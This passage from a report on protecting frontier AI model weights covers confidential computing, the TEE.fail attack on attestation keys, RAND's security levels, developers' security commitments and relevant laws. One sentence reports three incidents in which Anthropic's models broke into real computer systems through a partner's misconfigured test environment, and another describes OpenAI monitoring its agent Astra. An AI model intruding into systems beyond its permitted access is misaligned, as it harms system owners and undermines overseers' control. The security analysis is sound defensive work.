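All these controls protect the stored files. Confidential computing extends the protection to the serving machine, which has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Nvidia brought it to its AI chips with the H100, which shipped with the feature in 2023 according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The protection also needs a suitable main processor from Intel or AMD, and it works roughly as follows:

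1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that stays inside the chip. The data centre's staff see only encrypted memory.
2. As the software loads, the processor calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of it, called a measurement.
3. The H100 starts in confidential mode and proves its identity with a key that Nvidia built into it. The virtual machine checks the proof and opens an encrypted channel to the chip.
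4. The virtual machine asks the developer's key service for the key to the weights. The service sends back a fresh random number. The processor and the H100 each return a signed report that contains this number and their measurements.
5. The key service checks the signatures against the makers' certificates and compares the measurements with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
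6. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them in its protected memory and passes them through the encrypted channel to the H100, which runs the model.

The fourth and fifth steps are called remote attestation. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. If someone changes the serving software, even by adding one line that copies the weights to a file, its measurement no longer matches and the key service does not release the key.

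An administrator at the cloud provider therefore can't read the weights just by logging in to the machine, and a thief who copies the encrypted files from storage can't open them elsewhere. But approved software may contain a flaw that lets an attacker read the weights, and the key service will still accept that software. An insider who can add a program to the approved list can also get around the check.

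Engineers have to approve a new measurement for every software update, and they can't easily inspect a faulty machine's memory to find out what went wrong. Moving data through encrypted channels also takes extra work, which matters most when a machine loads a large model.

The H100 blocks outside access to its memory, which sits in the same package as the processor, but does not encrypt it. Large models need several chips that constantly exchange data, and Nvidia designed Blackwell, the generation after the H100, to encrypt the links between chips too.

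According to SecurityWeek, RAND estimated in 2024 that security measures of this kind could take five years to put in place. Some of the technology arrived sooner, including the confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs that Google announced in May 2025, but attacks have advanced just as quickly.

### Physical attacks on confidential computing

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for protected areas like the confidential virtual machine. The researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between the two. The device costs about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk.

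The weakness is that the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data under the same key always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who watches the memory traffic can see when a value repeats and gradually work out secrets from the pattern. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an article about TEE.fail and two related attacks, identifies deterministic encryption as the root cause of all three. Adding randomness would produce a different result each time, but it would need extra memory and time.

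The two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use, so it also affects the newest protections from Intel and AMD, according to SecurityWeek.

The researchers extracted attestation keys, which the processor uses to sign its reports. With such a key, an attacker can forge a report that describes an ordinary machine as a protected one. In the steps above, the key service would accept the forged report and release the key to the weights. The researchers showed that they could also defeat Nvidia's protection this way, because it relies on the processor's. They said attackers could "run AI workloads without any TEE protections" (The Hacker News, 2025).

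An attacker may not need to get into the developer's data centre. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel or AMD processor, the attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to pose as a protected machine. They would still need the encrypted weights and a credential that the key service accepts.

Intel and AMD both published advisories about TEE.fail. According to OffSeq's *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack Extracts Secrets*, both companies consider physical attacks on the memory connection out of scope for their products' protections. SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix. OffSeq knew of no use of the attack outside research. It says the researchers recommend software countermeasures but consider them potentially expensive and complex.

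The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards but not its software. It is much less helpful for a developer that wants to protect weights from the company that owns the building, which is one of the main reasons to use confidential computing.

Developers can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to processors they have listed individually, at known sites, and by removing a processor from the list if someone opens its server. An attacker would then have to tamper with a listed machine, and locks, cameras and seals make that harder.

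Some attacks need no physical access. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, which researchers used in 2024 to extract model weights by watching patterns in encrypted data. It also lists a flaw that Google found in February 2025 in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code. An attacker could exploit that flaw to load malicious code beneath the protected machine. Manufacturers can fix such flaws with updates, and a key service can withhold keys from processors that haven't installed them.

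Confidential computing is still worth having because a dishonest administrator would need a difficult attack, rather than a simple login, to steal the weights. It works best alongside guarded buildings and egress limits, not in place of them.

### What an owner can do after a leak

After weights are stolen, the owner can try to prove where a copy came from, have hosting sites remove it, and help the police find the thief.

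The hidden 128-bit watermark that Brown and colleagues tested could show which site or customer a leaked copy came from, if each were given a different watermark. Even a damaged watermark can be strong evidence, because the chance that an unrelated 128-bit string matches at least 100 of its bits is about one in 18 billion. If the owner compares the recovered watermark with 1,000 candidates, the chance of a false match is about one in 18 million.

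A thief who knows about the watermark can try to remove it. Two customers may also find the label by comparing their copies for differences.

Fingerprints identify a model without needing a separate label for each copy. The simplest is a cryptographic hash of the file, which a hosting site can use to recognise exact copies. The hash changes if even one weight changes, so quantization or brief further training defeats it. More robust methods compare patterns in the weights, or test whether the suspect model responds to secret questions with the unusual answers the owner trained the original to give.

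An owner can fingerprint a model by training it to give unusual answers to secret questions. The owner can then ask a hosted service those questions without needing to see its files. But a thief can filter out the unusual answers or train the model to stop giving them, and a fingerprint shared by all copies does not reveal which one leaked. The owner also has to find the service and be able to query it, so this method cannot detect a stolen model that an intelligence agency runs on a private network.

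Takedown requests work on public sites, whose operators usually want to stay within the law. The requests do little against peer-to-peer sharing or people who post the files again, as the NovelAI leak showed. Each notice can also draw attention to the files.

Prosecutors need to connect the theft to a person they can bring to court. Logs that the intruder couldn't erase help with this, and a watermark may narrow the search to one customer or data centre. An employee or a company with assets in the same country has a lot to lose, a criminal group abroad has less, and a state intelligence service probably has nothing to fear from a foreign court.

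A court can order a defendant to delete the files, but it can't check every disk, and its order doesn't bind strangers who have already downloaded a copy.

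## How secure are the leading developers, and what does the law require?

How much protection weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their money, staff, time and skill, and defines a security level to match each class. No leading developer has published a commitment to reach the highest level, and the laws that mention weights mostly let companies choose their own level.

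### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

Each level in the table includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources for one operation | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 | Access rules and logs, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on monitored servers, keys in a key service, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
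| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | About ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Far fewer people with access, approval by several people, decoys, suppliers as secure as the developer |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, egress limits built into hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage cut off from all other networks, supervised access for everyone, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources |

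SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the attacker gives the operation. The agencies in the SL4 row can run more than 100 such operations a year, while even the most capable states can mount only a handful at the SL5 scale. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to stop the matching attackers, but it is less confident about SL5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

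RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has the same chance *q* of getting through each of *n* layers, then:

chance of getting through all of them = *q*ⁿ

With *q* at 30%, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time against two layers, 0.8% against four and less than 0.01% against eight. These figures assume that the layers are independent, so four layers controlled by one administrator's account count as one.

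RAND warns that extra spending on defenses against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, so a company with SL4 networks and a poorly guarded backup does not have SL4 security. SL2 deliberately excludes protection against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

The higher levels disrupt ordinary work. SL5 allows no way to recover a lost key. It also forbids engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a running service.

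RAND's experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### How far away is SL5?

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It expected some of the work to take years.

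Models in public use are the hardest to secure. The SL5 benchmark requires weights to stay on a fully isolated network except in production, where the model has to answer customers, and RAND wanted more research into special hardware that could run a model without exposing its weights. A developer could therefore reach SL5 for its unreleased models well before it could for the ones it sells.

The main effort to specify SL5 is a task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, including AI developers, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials. According to a staff profile from MATS, a research training programme, over 100 security specialists are involved. The team has written the first SL5 standard and is building mock data centres in coordination with leading developers.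 It wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 for developers' "core internal operations", which fits RAND's view that public services will be harder to secure.

The draft standard starts with the work that takes longest, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and training an organisation to work under the rules. It therefore urges developers to begin now if they want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of the task force's director, describes the aim as raising the probability that developers are protected by then.

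*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led RAND's study, proposes a national programme to reach SL5. Nevo also argues that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, the budgets in the table are already a poor guide to what attackers can do. Ten criminals with a capable model might be able to do what took 100 state specialists in 2024, and a developer that stopped at SL3 would face attackers it had not planned for.

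### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic has published unusually detailed commitments, so changes are easy to trace. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons required a set of safeguards called ASL-3. The security measures in ASL-3 were meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not states that target Anthropic specifically.

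In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that the standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the change excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a prompt that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

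That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because one person can give everyone a model without safeguards by posting the files online, as the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu showed.

A February 2026 rewrite went further by separating what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. A later version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

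| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research; central logs of all critical development work, which AI checks for suspicious behaviour | Security roughly at SL4, and a strong argument that not even users backed by top states could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights |

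SL4 appears only in the right-hand column, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally. The last row also sets a higher standard than SL4 as RAND defines it, because stopping the top-priority operations of the most cyber-capable states requires SL5.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay its work when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched, and it may delay in other cases. On 30 November it postponed training its latest model by at least six weeks (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model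 to address security* (Johnson, 2026) links the delay to safeguards against unauthorised hacking and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is ready to extend it if "safety and security progress" falls short by January. Neither report indicates that weights were stolen.

Some promises have become firmer. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had started its planned security research projects and set more detailed goals for them. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted version.

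Outside checks on Anthropic are limited. Its policy requires an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, although a trust that helps govern the company can request a review at any time. Reviewers must have experience testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but they are not required to have experience in network security, which they would need to judge an egress limit or a key service. Another outside firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures worked.

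### What the other developers promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bases security requirements on a model's capabilities rather than on a class of attacker. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability. This gap became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI prepared for a model called Astra to approach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI then began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls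 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set out the commitments below in 2025, and may have revised them since.

| Developer and date | Attackers it aims to stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Most attackers outside governments, and states' untargeted attacks | Excludes sophisticated insiders; recommends SL4 but does not promise it |
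| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not tied to a class of attacker | No specified response to Critical capability in the 2025 text |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those matching SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's abilities | The levels are recommendations, and adoption may depend on other developers |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not tied to a class of attacker | At the highest risk, only what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
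| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated attackers outside governments | Makes no such claim about states |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 does not cover insiders, so under this framework a model that could help build a biological weapon might have no special protection against a dishonest employee. Google's security may well be better than the minimum it recommends.

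xAI's commitment is the boldest of the five in form, because the company wrote that its security was already sufficient to stop such a thief. It did not publish evidence that would let an outsider test this.

Cloud hosts and other partners get less attention than employees. OpenAI said it would give "recommended security controls" to outside organisations that run risky tests on Astra. This is weaker than Anthropic's policy, which requires equivalent controls at its cloud partners, because a partner can ignore a recommendation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems, and traces them to a misconfigured test environment run by a partner company.

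In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the audits would be both internal and external. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

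### What the law requires

Three laws deal directly with the weights of the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The EU also has a code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the act. The companies' frameworks now also serve as legal documents. OpenAI (2026), for example, published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code.

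| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | Generally more than 10²⁵ operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Any provider of such a model in the EU |
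| Duty to protect weights | Publish a security approach and follow it | Much the same | Adequate cybersecurity; the code lists measures |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious security breach, under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

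Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the EU's computing threshold but well below California's. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 6.4 × 10²⁵. If that is right, even GPT-5 could fall below California's threshold, although OpenAI would still have duties for any model above it.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law does not set a security level, so a developer that promises SL4 and delivers SL3 can be fined even though one that promises and delivers only SL2 complies. This makes public promises enforceable but gives companies a reason to promise less.

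Under California's reporting rule, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. This is a large gap, because a developer could know that a leading model had been stolen and not have to report it under that heading if no one was killed or injured. The state would then learn of the theft only if it led to another reportable event or the developer chose to disclose it.

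New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It required developers to report a theft of weights if there was clear evidence that the theft raised the risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act largely follows California's definitions so, as in California, developers probably won't have to report a theft that injures nobody. New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's and will set up an office to oversee developers.

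The EU code requires the most of developers. Those that sign it must name the kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers not backed by a state. They must keep a register of every stored copy of the weights, encrypt the copies and restrict the software that can read them. Under the code, copying weights out of a developer's systems can be a serious breach even if no one is hurt.

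Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the AI Act's requirement of adequate cybersecurity and show the European Commission by other means that it does. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

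The United States has no comparable federal statute. Its general laws against hacking and trade secret theft punish the thief but do not require the owner to protect the files. Anthropic (2026) proposes a federal law but argues that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passes a strong one.

### Would these laws cover Fireworks?

The three laws probably don't apply to Fireworks, because they place their duties on developers and Fireworks mainly hosts models that other companies trained. Tuning a model does not change this in most cases. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses at least a third as much computation as the original training, and ordinary tuning uses far less. Many of the open models Fireworks serves are also below the laws' thresholds for training computation.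 Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 is at about 6% of California's threshold and 58% of the EU's.

Even if SB 53 had applied, the October 2026 intrusions would not have been reportable as a theft of weights, because nobody reported a death or injury. Uber notified state authorities under ordinary privacy laws, which protect personal details such as drivers' licence data. A customer whose tuned model was copied has no equivalent right under those laws and depends on its contract with the host. In Europe, the general cybersecurity directive NIS2 requires cloud providers to give early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours, and it might apply to a host like Fireworks.

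A covered company that stored unreleased weights with a host would have to address those copies in its security plan, and the EU code explicitly requires the register to cover every location where weights are stored. The law therefore affects hosts indirectly, through their largest customers' contracts, which does little to protect a small company that stores its only model with the same host.

### How much security is warranted?

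The argument for starting early on protection against states is that buildings and hardware for SL5 take years, while a new model takes months. A developer that waits until a model is clearly dangerous will have to store it in whatever facility it has. The SL5 task force also argues that secure weights would keep unsafe models away from hostile states and allow more time for research on controlling those models.

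Some people who share this worry object to making such protection a condition of further training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a slower pace, with outside evaluators inside the companies and legal limits on AI that improves itself, but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Advocates of SL5 can reply that a lead over a rival state is worth little if that state can copy the weights.

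Both sides are weighing research time against the chance of theft. Counting only a developer's lead, stricter security pays for itself if:

reduction in the chance of theft × months of lead lost in a theft > months of research lost to security

Suppose stricter security slowed research by a fifth, so that the developer lost 2.4 months of progress over a year. If a theft gave away the ten-month lead estimated earlier for an unreleased model, the security would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 24 percentage points to make up for that delay. A cut that large is plausible if a top state is determined to get the model, but unlikely if the only threat is a few criminals. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would harm productivity most, so the assumed slowdown of a fifth could be far too high or too low. The calculation also leaves out attacks using the stolen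 model, which could matter more than the lost lead.

The cost of security would favour large firms. A programme that costs $50 million a year would take 1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $5 billion, but half of revenue at a company with $100 million. California and New York avoid much of this problem by placing their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic, in its policy, also asks regulators to spare small developers unnecessary work. But a small company can train a dangerous model, and an exemption based on revenue leaves that model with the weakest protection.

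Open-weight models weaken the case for guarding older closed models. The EU code reflects this by exempting a model from the security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. Open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a developer could relax its protection of a model within about a year of release, but the exemption does not cover the newest models.

It makes sense to apply SL4 and SL5 to unreleased models first. They don't serve customers yet, few people need the files, and their theft would erase more of a developer's lead than the theft of a released model. The drawback is that the measures would mostly inconvenience the researchers working on those models, whose speed developers most want to protect.
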